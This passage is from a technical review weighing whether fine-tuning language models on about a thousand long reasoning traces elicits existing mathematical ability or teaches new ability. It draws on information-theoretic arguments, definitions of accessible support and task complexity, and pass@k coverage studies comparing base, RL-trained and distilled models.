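The value of more examples also depended on which model wrote them. Kopiczko and colleagues trained the Olmo model for 16 passes over mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B, and its average score was 26.1% with 400 traces and 35.5% with 1,600. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the average rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%. The number of updates quadrupled in both cases, so extra practice alone can't explain why the gain was so much larger with the stronger teacher. The student seems to have taken something from the content of the traces, which is easier to explain if they teach the model than if they only get it to start reasoning.

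### How much information a thousand traces carry

We can estimate how much information a thousand long traces contain using information theory, which measures a text's content by how hard it is to predict. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, that token carries −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half carries one bit, and a token the model is certain of carries none. The sum over all the tokens in a solution is, apart from the choice of unit, the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimizes.

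Suppose a dataset has 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each, and the untuned model's average loss on them is 0.5 bits per token. The dataset then carries 1,000 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 2.5 million bits, or about 310 kilobytes. Picking one format out of a million takes only about 20 bits. If the final answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, they carry at most about 10 bits each, or 10,000 in total, so almost all of the information is in the reasoning that leads to them.

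The values are assumptions, but 0.5 bits per token is reasonable. Even after one pass through Kopiczko and colleagues' largest dataset, the models' top prediction for the next token was right only about 76% of the time. Each of the other 24% of tokens had a probability of at most one half and therefore carried at least one bit, so the average was at least 0.24 bits per token.

This also suggests another explanation for why repetition helps. A model may need many passes to absorb what a small dataset contains. After 32 passes, the models predicted essentially every token of their training traces correctly, and their scores had generally stopped improving by about the time they reached that accuracy. If this explanation is right, the success of 400 traces is compatible with new learning.

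The calculation shows that a thousand traces can hold enough information to convey a new method, which answers the objection that they are too few to teach one. It doesn't prove that the model learned anything useful, because much of the information in a trace concerns its wording or the particular numbers in a problem.

### What a new output layer can't supply

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of what a model gains from tuning is superficial. A language model's inner layers relate the tokens in a text to one another and produce a list of numbers, which a final output layer converts into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by retraining the output layer alone, because the inner layers, where they locate its understanding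 of the text, stay the same.

One experiment used a Llama 2 base model and the chat model that Meta had made from it. The base model's inner layers were frozen, and a trainable correction, ΔW, was added to its output layer's weights, W. Its next-token probabilities were then calculated from (W + ΔW)h, where h is the output of the frozen layers. Both models received the same text, and training adjusted ΔW to bring the base model's probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. Copying the chat model, rather than training on new examples, kept outside knowledge out of the comparison.

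For avoiding toxic and harmful responses, the new output layer did as well as the full chat model. It did less well on GSM8K's word problems:

| Model | Base (%) | Base with new output layer (%) | Full chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics, so by Chen and colleagues' definition the other 42% was not superficial. In one of their examples, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices. With the new output layer, it correctly multiplied each price by the number of dozens, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

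Chen and colleagues' result supports new learning only indirectly. The chat model went through Meta's full chat training rather than a short course of long reasoning traces, so the 42% can't be assumed to hold for LIMO or s1. The change in the inner layers might reflect better access to arithmetic the model had already learned, rather than a new ability. Finding out whether tuning builds new mechanisms there would require looking inside the model. The "superficial" part also nearly quadrupled the smaller model's score. If changing how a model sets out its work can improve its score that much, the line between format and ability depends heavily on how one defines them.

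## Two ways to define the difference

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before fine-tuning and nine times in ten afterward. One researcher can say the model could already solve it, while another can say that one success in a thousand isn't an ability. They agree on what happened, so more experiments won't help until they define what it means for an ability to be "already there".

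Two groups proposed definitions in 2026, one based on how often a model produces a behaviour and the other on how much information someone must supply before the model performs well. Under both, whether a model already had an ability is partly a matter of degree.

### What a model can reach

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that both SFT and reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviours already within a model's reach or extend that reach. They therefore object to treating SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, with limited sampling and computation. Training counts as elicitation if it only changes how likely those behaviours are, and as creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

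The words "in practice" matter because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero. The model's last step is the softmax function, which exponentiates the score of every possible next token and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The support of a distribution is everything with a probability above zero, so a model's support includes every string. In this strict sense, even a network with random weights can already write a correct solution to any AIME problem, and no training could create a capability.

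Li and Liu describe training as a trade-off between producing better responses and staying close to the original model. Let p₀(y) be the untuned model's probability for a response y, and q(y) the probability after training. Each response has an energy E(y), which is low if the training signal favours it. The best q minimises

E_q[E] + β KL(q, p₀)

where E_q[E] is the average energy of responses drawn from q. KL(q, p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. To find the minimum, they differentiate with respect to each q(y), using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to one. This gives E(y) + β[log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0, and therefore

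q*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(−E(y)/β)

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its energy, then rescaled. In reinforcement learning, the energy is the negative of the reward.

Suppose the untuned model takes a certain wrong approach to a problem with probability 0.5 and the right approach with probability 0.001. The wrong approach is then 500 times as likely as the right one. Tuning makes the right approach the more likely of the two if its reward is higher by more than β ln 500, which is 0.62 when β is 0.1. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the odds of the right approach rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and it goes from 0.1% of responses to about 96%. On a test, that would look like a new ability. Li and Liu would call it elicitation, provided that about a thousand attempts count as practical.

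The formula doesn't show where elicitation ends. Even if the right approach started with a probability of one in a billion, a β of 0.04 would be low enough to make it dominant. Real training would probably never reach that point, because the model has to produce the right approach before anyone can reward it, which would take about a billion attempts on average.

The formula can describe SFT on almost any set of demonstrations. If we define the energy as −β log(p_demo(y)/p₀(y)), where p_demo is the distribution of the demonstrations, q* matches p_demo exactly. Li and Liu acknowledge that SFT doesn't calculate such an energy. Calling SFT a reweighting of the original model therefore rules out very little, and the definition depends almost entirely on what counts as accessible.

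### Basins, tails and barriers

Li and Liu sort behaviours into four regimes by how hard they are to reach. The model already produces a behaviour in a basin reliably, so training only has to stabilise it. They place much of instruction following and style in this regime, which would cover most of what LIMA's examples did. A behaviour in the tail rarely appears in a single attempt but does appear when the model is sampled repeatedly. Training can make such a behaviour common and greatly raise a benchmark score, as in the example above, without adding anything the model could not already produce.

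Some behaviours lie behind a barrier, meaning the model must get through a series of unlikely steps to succeed. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It would complete the solution once in 10^20 attempts. But if a program could check each step and let the model retry it, the model would need only 200 tries at single steps on average. Search, feedback on individual steps and outside tools can all get a model past a barrier this way, and Li and Liu count this as discovery rather than reweighting.

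The last regime, which they call unsupported, contains behaviours to which the untuned model assigns zero probability. The energy in the SFT formula becomes infinite there, and training needs new information from outside. Strictly, this regime is empty because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. It makes more sense as a limiting case for behaviours so unlikely that no realistic budget would reach them.

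The boundaries between these regimes depend on the number of attempts, the sampling method, how researchers judge success and what they count as the same behaviour. A behaviour with a probability of 0.001 has about a 6% chance of appearing in 64 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 99% in 5,000. If a 5,000-token trace has an average surprisal of half a bit per token under the untuned model, the model would produce that exact text with a probability of 2^−2,500, but it might produce some correct solution to the same problem quite often. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no unique estimator and offer it as a diagnostic concept. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, use one possible estimate, whether a model gets at least one verified success within a stated number of attempts. By this measure, they found that models trained with RLVR lost the ability to solve more questions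 than they gained.

SFT on a stronger teacher's traces can fall into either category. The traces may contain behaviours the student couldn't already produce, which isn't possible when a model is trained only on its own successful attempts. Li and Liu write that good demonstrations can pass on behaviours the student wouldn't have produced by itself. One of the two papers they cite for this is *LIMO*, though Ye and colleagues mostly interpret their result as elicitation.

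The answer may also differ from problem to problem. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the untuned Qwen model already solved some of AIME24's medium problems. With eight attempts at each of the 12 hard problems, it scored 1%, which amounts to a single success, so it never solved the other 11. Fine-tuning on a thousand traces might then elicit solutions to the medium problems and create the ability to solve some of the hard ones, unless the untuned model could sometimes solve those too, given more attempts.

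### Counting the bits

The other definition comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues. It defines a task T as a range of inputs, such as grade-school word problems, with a rule for scoring the outputs. The task's complexity at a performance level δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average. A program that solved 90% of GSM8K's word problems with no help would have to interpret English, plan each calculation and carry it out, so it would presumably be very long.

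The program can be much shorter if it can use a language model. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ with free access to a model's weights, θ, so C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is how much information the model contains about the task. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits is enough to reach δ with the model, or C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that pretrained models can reach a high δ with a small b on many useful tasks that are complex without the model.

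This definition puts several arguments that had seemed unrelated on a common scale. Supporters of the hypothesis had pointed out that adaptation can work with few training examples, small changes to the weights, or a prompt alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each of these methods into a program and count its bits.

Training examples are counted by including them in the program, along with a script that trains the model on them. The examples are first compressed using the model's own predictions, so tokens the model expects take up very little space. When the program runs, the model decompresses one batch, trains on it, and uses its updated weights to decompress the next.

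To change the weights, they use low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen weights. The program stores the adapter's values, at 16 bits each in the standard version. For prompts, it stores compressed text that goes in front of every question. They don't count Python's libraries or the work of finding the program.

They applied this to three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, using checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. The table shows some of the programs that raised those scores.

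| Pretrained model | Program length in bits | Approximate size | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | 4,358 | 0.5 kilobytes | 72.2 |
| Olmo3 32B | 1.2 × 10^6 | 151 kilobytes | 78.4 |
| Olmo3 7B | 5 × 10^6 | 0.6 megabytes | 67.6 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 × 10^10 | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4 |

The prompting methods generally gave the shortest programs, and their Python script takes up 3,704 bits. If one of them produced the 4,358-bit program, the prompt itself needed only about 650 bits. A frozen model that solves 72% of the problems after such a short prompt already had most of the competence, and its starting score must have been low largely because nothing indicated what kind of answer to give. At grade-school level, this is good evidence for latent competence, the strongest form of the unlocking claim.

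The 50-billion-bit program is much weaker evidence in the other direction. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take about 48 billion bits to store at 16 bits each, so the program must be close to a full copy of the fine-tuned model. A shorter program almost certainly exists. Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tuned the full model on a mathematics dataset they estimate at about 3 × 10^7 bits. If the training run is exactly repeatable, a program containing the dataset and a training script could rebuild the same weights with more than a thousand times fewer bits. They make a similar argument against a method that stores one bit per weight, pointing out that the dataset is much smaller.

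All their lengths are upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. A short program therefore proves that the task needs little information, but a long one doesn't prove that it needs a lot, since a shorter program may exist. They also have no estimate of C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so they can't calculate how much information a model contains about a task. Changing the programming language alters complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount matters when the whole program is 4,358 bits and most of it is Python.

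### What post-training does to the length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-trained models hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits, whereas pretrained Olmo3 7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best score. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

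The measurements are equally consistent with post-training teaching the model something new. Post-training writes information into the weights, and the weights don't count towards the program's length. If post-training had taught the model grade-school mathematics from scratch, C(T_δ | θ) would have fallen too. No program in the search got pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4%, so the extra 24 points after post-training may be a new ability, or the search may have missed a better program.

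The comparison also includes more than post-training. Both models' post-training data contained GSM8K training material, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result. They ran the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of logical inference, to separate out this effect. Mid-training also came between the two versions. SmolLM3 trained on 3.2 trillion tokens in that period, about 85 times the 37.5 billion unique tokens of its post-training. Mid-training probably accounts for some of the improvement, and even the post-training was far larger than that of LIMO or s1.

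### Do the replies to the critics work?

Raghavendra and colleagues argued that the hypothesis is an oversimplification because reasoning scores keep rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this assumes a model must reach its best performance quickly, which their definition doesn't require. Since δ is part of the definition, a task can need very little information for a good score and much more for an excellent one. In their results, Olmo3 32B's score rises from 72.2% to 78.4% with a program 275 times as long, and even their largest programs add little more.

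The reply is right about saturation. Raghavendra and colleagues' power law describes much the same curve, but it gives the number of examples needed to reach accuracy δ, which grows as δ^b, where b is a fitted constant, not a program length. The length of a program that stores those examples grows at roughly the same rate. With b = 5, reaching 60% accuracy takes nearly eight times as many examples as reaching 40%. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that models with better starting scores stayed ahead as they trained on more data, as one would expect if a task's complexity depends on the model's weights.

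But the reply weakens the original claim. Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn their capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, which an experiment seems able to refute. The new version is that many tasks need a relatively small program for relatively high performance, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for either. If a critic showed that good reasoning takes ten megabytes, a supporter could still call that small. The reply also leaves out Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that the later examples improved reasoning rather than formatting. Task complexity doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of improvement.

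Chen and colleagues found that a new output layer recovered only part of the mathematical gain from chat training, and concluded that the rest wasn't superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same approach on Olmo3 7B, where it scored lower than other programs and needed more bits. The high bit count is unsurprising, since the output layer of Llama 2 7B, for example, has about 131 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can extract it.

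This reply is stronger. A prompt changes none of the weights, but it affects the calculations in every layer, and for Olmo3 32B a short program was enough for most of the improvement. So the failure of a new output layer doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. But Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that how much a prompt can do depends on the model. They tried a prompt called URIAL, which uses a few restyled examples to make a base model behave like an assistant. It raised Llama 2 7B's GSM8K score by only about one point, far less than the new output layer did. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the prompt reached 17.7%, about five points below the output layer. URIAL wasn't designed for mathematics, so a better prompt might have done more, but the older models may also have had less to bring out. The two groups are also asking different questions. Chen and colleagues want to know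 where in the model a change has to happen, which can't be determined from the length of a program.

### Leaving out what doesn't carry over

Program length counts everything in a reasoning trace, including wording and numbers that are useless on the next problem. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that tries to leave such details out. They train a model on a dataset and add up its loss on each example the first time it sees it, before it learns from that example. They then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

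EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the model's losses on 1,000 examples total 2,000 bits when it first sees them, and its average loss on new examples after training is 1.5 bits, the excess description length is 500 bits. If the answers in the dataset are random, the excess description length is close to zero, however thoroughly the model memorises them.

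Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall steadily in elicitation as the dataset grows, because the first examples produce most of the improvement. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example can show it which one the user wants. In teaching, they expect that the excess per example can rise at first, because a model may need to see several parts of a skill before any of them helps on new problems. *Bits That Count* (2026), which applies the measure to language models, reports that a few bits from one example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the capability is latent. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap.

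In one experiment, teaching a model multiplication beforehand reduced the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the later training then looked like elicitation. This suggests the measure picks up a real difference. It would be harder to apply to LIMO or s1, which train on long reasoning traces. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that matter, such as the final answer, because learning a format can distort the early measurements. But in a long trace, most of what the student might learn comes before the answer. Scoring the whole trace would also count learning the phrases the teacher uses often, which recur in new traces but don't help solve problems. The result also depends on the training procedure, so two groups could get different numbers from the same model and data.

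### When the definitions disagree

For a single problem, accessible support and task complexity measure nearly the same thing. A solution that appears once in a thousand attempts takes about 10 bits to specify, and one that appears once in a billion takes about 30, because each extra bit doubles the number of attempts needed.

The two definitions can disagree when the task includes problems nobody has seen yet, because a program can't store the right choice for each one and has to supply a general way of choosing well. A model might solve every problem in a set about once in a thousand attempts and still need many thousands of examples to become reliable. Li and Liu would call that training elicitation if the budget were several thousand attempts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure would give the task a high complexity, at least until someone found a shorter program.

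The opposite can also happen, because task complexity doesn't limit how long a program runs. A program that learns chess by playing against itself can be very short, since it needs little more than the rules and a training procedure. Yet after enough computation, it plays far better than its starting network could. Judged by program length alone, training seems to have added almost nothing, but by Li and Liu's definition it created the skill.

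The s1 result is hard to place under either definition. If the earlier estimate of 2.5 million bits for a thousand traces is about right, a program of roughly that length is enough to bring Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to about 50% on AIME24. The program is tiny compared with Qwen2.5's pretraining corpus, but more than 500 times as long as the one that took Olmo3 32B to 72% on grade-school mathematics. Without a threshold for "superficial", its length doesn't settle the dispute. The accessible support definition suggests a direct test, in which the untuned model gets many more attempts at the same problems.

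## Whether the base model could already solve the problems

Sampling the untuned model many times on each problem can reveal solutions it finds only once in a few hundred tries, which a test with one attempt per problem would usually miss. If fine-tuning only makes existing solutions more likely, the untuned model should, with enough attempts, solve every problem the tuned model solves. If fine-tuning teaches the model something new, the tuned model should solve some problems that the untuned model fails every time.

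### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@256, the chance that it solves the problem at least once in 256 attempts, is about 92%. A problem that the model nearly always fails in an ordinary test can therefore count as solved under pass@256. The average of pass@k over a set of problems is the model's coverage, the share of the set that it solves at least once in k attempts.

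Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose that one attempt in 100 is correct and k is 50. Half of all groups of 50 include the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1% into the first formula would give about 39%, and this shortcut comes out too low on average. The second formula is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value.

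### Curves that cross under reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models trained with RLVR, which learn only from their own attempts. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They used six problem sets, from GSM8K's grade-school questions to AIME24. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most sets and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, which are both school competitions.

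On every problem set, the RL-trained model leads when each model gets one attempt, but the base model overtakes it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model leads by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

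Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on another 821.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
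| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the number of test problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. Less varied output explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, until other RL-trained models were as unpredictable as their base models. The base models still solved a wider range of problems.

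Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that the damage from RLVR occurs on problems that the base model solves on fewer than 10% of attempts but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. RLVR typically samples a small group of attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt, so nothing reinforces the rare solution. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the shared weights, and the model can lose the rare solution before it is ever rewarded.

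Training can avoid this loss. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that curriculum training, which chooses problems near the limit of the model's ability, often improved pass@k at both small and large k. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@128 from 36.7% to 53.3%, although the original and trained models tied at 256 attempts.

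These experiments bear on the question about reasoning traces mainly by showing how much a model can improve without any gain in coverage. The strong RL-trained models Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24, but the base models still overtook them. The s1 model gained 23 points on the same exam, and a gain of that size doesn't imply that it can solve problems its starting model couldn't.

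### A distilled model that stays ahead

Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the Qwen model on R1's output. The distilled model's curve stayed well above the base model's at every k they plotted. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher and so widens the range of problems the student can solve.

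A larger student shows a similar gap. According to *K2-Think* (2025), a model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B had higher coverage than its base model on AIME24 at every sampling budget. The fine-tuned model's coverage levelled off near 93%, or 28 of the 30 problems, at about 128 attempts. The base model was still improving at that point, so more attempts might have narrowed the gap.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, also credit distillation with extending what their student could solve. They trained Phi-4-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, in two rounds on R1's solutions, then used preference training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and finally reinforcement learning. Coverage on AIME24 rose substantially between the starting model and the end of preference training. But they plotted no coverage curve for the model after distillation and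 before preference training, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Reinforcement learning then raised the curve by about 7 more points on average, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for models that hadn't been distilled first.

These students were trained on far more examples than LIMO or s1. DeepSeek used about 800,000 to train its distilled models, and Xu and colleagues collected around 10 million solutions to 1.6 million questions. A student can learn new mathematics from that much text, as well as a new way of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tries to separate these effects by training a second student with a procedure meant to pass on the reasoning pattern but no knowledge the base model lacked. This student became more accurate but could not solve a wider range of problems, whereas DeepSeek's distilled model improved in both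 respects.

If that result generalises, LIMO and s1 should mostly have gained accuracy rather than coverage, because a thousand traces contain little mathematics that Qwen2.5 hadn't already seen. The experiment comes closest to a controlled test of that prediction, but it assumes that a reasoning pattern can be taught separately from the knowledge it uses, which is hard to guarantee. For example, a trace that shows when to try a substitution teaches both a habit and a fact about which problems substitution helps solve.

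### Fine-tuning can narrow coverage too

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always widen coverage, meaning success over many attempts. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found cases where single-attempt accuracy kept rising through training while coverage first rose and then fell. They attribute the decline to "forks in the road", points where a solution takes one of several plausible directions and nothing earlier in the text explains the choice. A model trained on such solutions learns to commit to a direction without learning how to choose it.

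They isolated the effect with an artificial task. Each problem defines two chains of variables that begin at the same variable, and the model must find the value at the end of one of them. Working forward from the start requires picking a chain at the first step, while working backward from the target does not. Two small models trained on backward solutions solved nearly every problem and kept doing so as training went on. When trained on forward solutions, they lost coverage and became highly confident in wrong branches as well as right ones.

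Nguyen and colleagues then kept the forward order but added a short explanation of why the chosen branch was correct, and the loss disappeared. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved at least 99% of the problems within 32 attempts at every checkpoint they reported, through 16 passes over the data. So the missing explanation, rather than the direction of the solution, caused the damage.

How a dataset mixes different approaches also matters. In another experiment, half the solutions to grade-school problems used ordinary language and half used Python code. Coverage eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but stayed almost stable when each came with both, even though the overall mix was the same. The models trained with one kind per problem seem to have learned irrelevant cues about which problems call for code.

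LIMO and s1K both give one trace per problem, and Ye and colleagues trained on LIMO's traces 15 times. This account predicts a loss under these conditions. But long traces often contain a failed approach, an explanation of why it failed and then a different approach. Such passages resemble the explanations that prevented the loss in the artificial task, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

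Nguyen and colleagues mostly measured losses from a peak that the models had reached earlier in fine-tuning, so coverage may still have been higher at the end of training than at the start. Making the model begin its answer with different likely first words, such as "Okay" or "To", brought back much of the coverage lost late in training. They see this as evidence that training suppresses alternative solutions rather than erasing them. The choice of first word may matter less than they suggest, since by the last checkpoint ordinary sampling at a higher temperature did almost as well.

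### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer without being able to solve the problem. Guessing uniformly at random among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would give a pass@1024 of 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%, which is around 19 of the 30 AIME24 problems. The RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B solved as many in Yue and colleagues' test. Language models' wrong answers cluster around plausible values instead of being spread evenly, so luck could contribute much less than this or, for some problems, more.

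To exclude problems that could be guessed, Yue and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the AIME24 problems immediately, with no reasoning, and discarded any it occasionally got right. On the 18 that remained, the base model's curve still rose above the RL-trained model's. The researchers then read the successful solutions to the hardest of these problems, those with an accuracy below 5%. The base model had reached the right answer on seven of them. One case was ambiguous, and for five of the other six, at least one solution was sound.

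Even careful grading can miss an error. The paper presents two base-model solutions as correct, picked by hand from 2,048 samples, and one of them contains two mistakes. The problem is to count the residents of a town who own all four of certain items. The model should add 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 2,024, but it uses 1,924. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the mistakes cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. In the same solution, the model twice notices that something has gone wrong and starts again, which is the kind of checking that LIMO's traces are supposed to elicit. So the base model sometimes checks its work, though not always well.

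Programming problems rule out guessing more reliably, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there. In one range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, an instruction-tuned Qwen model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 20, including only one that the original model had missed. So guessing can't fully explain why untuned models solve such a wide range of problems.

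Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose setting a minimum level of reliability. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. A model that succeeds half the time on every problem has a Cover@0.5 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of zero. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both, although the two models have the same pass@1. The new measure is related to the old one by

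pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all success rates τ, and as k grows, more of the weight shifts to success rates near zero. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%.

In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in a set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers, given 8,192 attempts. The share it solved dropped quickly once they required even modest reliability. On average across five types of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the untuned model solved 14.9% of problems at least one time in five and 1.1% at least four times in five. After training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, it solved 22.7% and 12.0%, respectively.

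The threshold τ determines what counts as accessible support. It removes guesses, but it can also remove rare, real solutions, which are the ones that matter for a claim of elicitation. For AIME, a 1% threshold would be well above the 0.1% success rate of uniform guessing and still credit a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts. A 20% threshold would mostly reproduce the original finding that untuned models are unreliable.

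Dragoi and colleagues also describe CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Its proposers argue that the apparent loss of ability after reinforcement learning comes from the ordinary way of scoring. A strict version would reject the solution to the town problem in which the mistakes cancel out.

Lucky guesses probably help untuned models more, since their output tends to be more varied. That makes the distilled model's lead in Yue and colleagues' test more impressive, because the lead held at large k, where lucky guesses help the base model most.

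### Long attempts against short ones

However, the comparison favours the distilled model because its attempts tend to be longer. Yue and colleagues allowed both models up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, but the two Qwen2.5-7B solutions they print are each about 1,000 tokens long, and a model trained on R1's traces often writes many times that. Alibaba also built Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a context window of 4,096 tokens, so that model couldn't have made good use of tokens beyond that point.

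A long reasoning trace can contain several attempts at a problem. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) converted traces into trees of partial solutions and counted the distinct solutions in each. Reasoning models did better than ordinary models prompted to reason step by step because they generated more varied solutions, not necessarily because they got each one right more often.

This alone could produce the curves that Yue and colleagues saw. Suppose that a base model solves a problem on 1% of its short attempts. A distilled model makes ten such attempts within one trace, each with the same 1% chance of success, and always recognises a correct one. Its pass@1 is about 10%. With 32 traces it makes 320 attempts, so its pass@32 is about 96%, compared with 28% for the base model. Its pass@k always equals the base model's pass@10k, so its curve stays above the base model's even though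 it can't solve anything new in a short attempt. Recognising a correct attempt is also an ability, and whether the extra tokens amount to a capability is a separate question. But comparing the models at equal k doesn't show how they compare at an equal number of tokens.

The prompts may add to the advantage. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, to avoid influencing their reasoning, and report that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (2025) reports that models trained on one of its corpora had notably low pass@k until supervised fine-tuning enabled them to write long chains of thought. The paper therefore compares its models after fine-tuning, as a fairer test of what they had learned from each corpus. Low pass@k before fine-tuning can mean either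 that a model lacks the knowledge or that it seldom writes enough to use it.

### No curve for a thousand traces

Nobody seems to have published pass@k curves at large k for both a student like LIMO or s1 and the model it started from. The curves for heavily distilled students are a poor substitute because of the students' size as well as the amount of data they were trained on. Yue and colleagues' distilled student and Xu and colleagues' both have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and fine-tuning on a thousand traces helps little at that size. Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini on LIMO's traces lowered its MATH500 score from 71.8% to 57.8%, and fine-tuning it on s1K lowered it to 47.0%.

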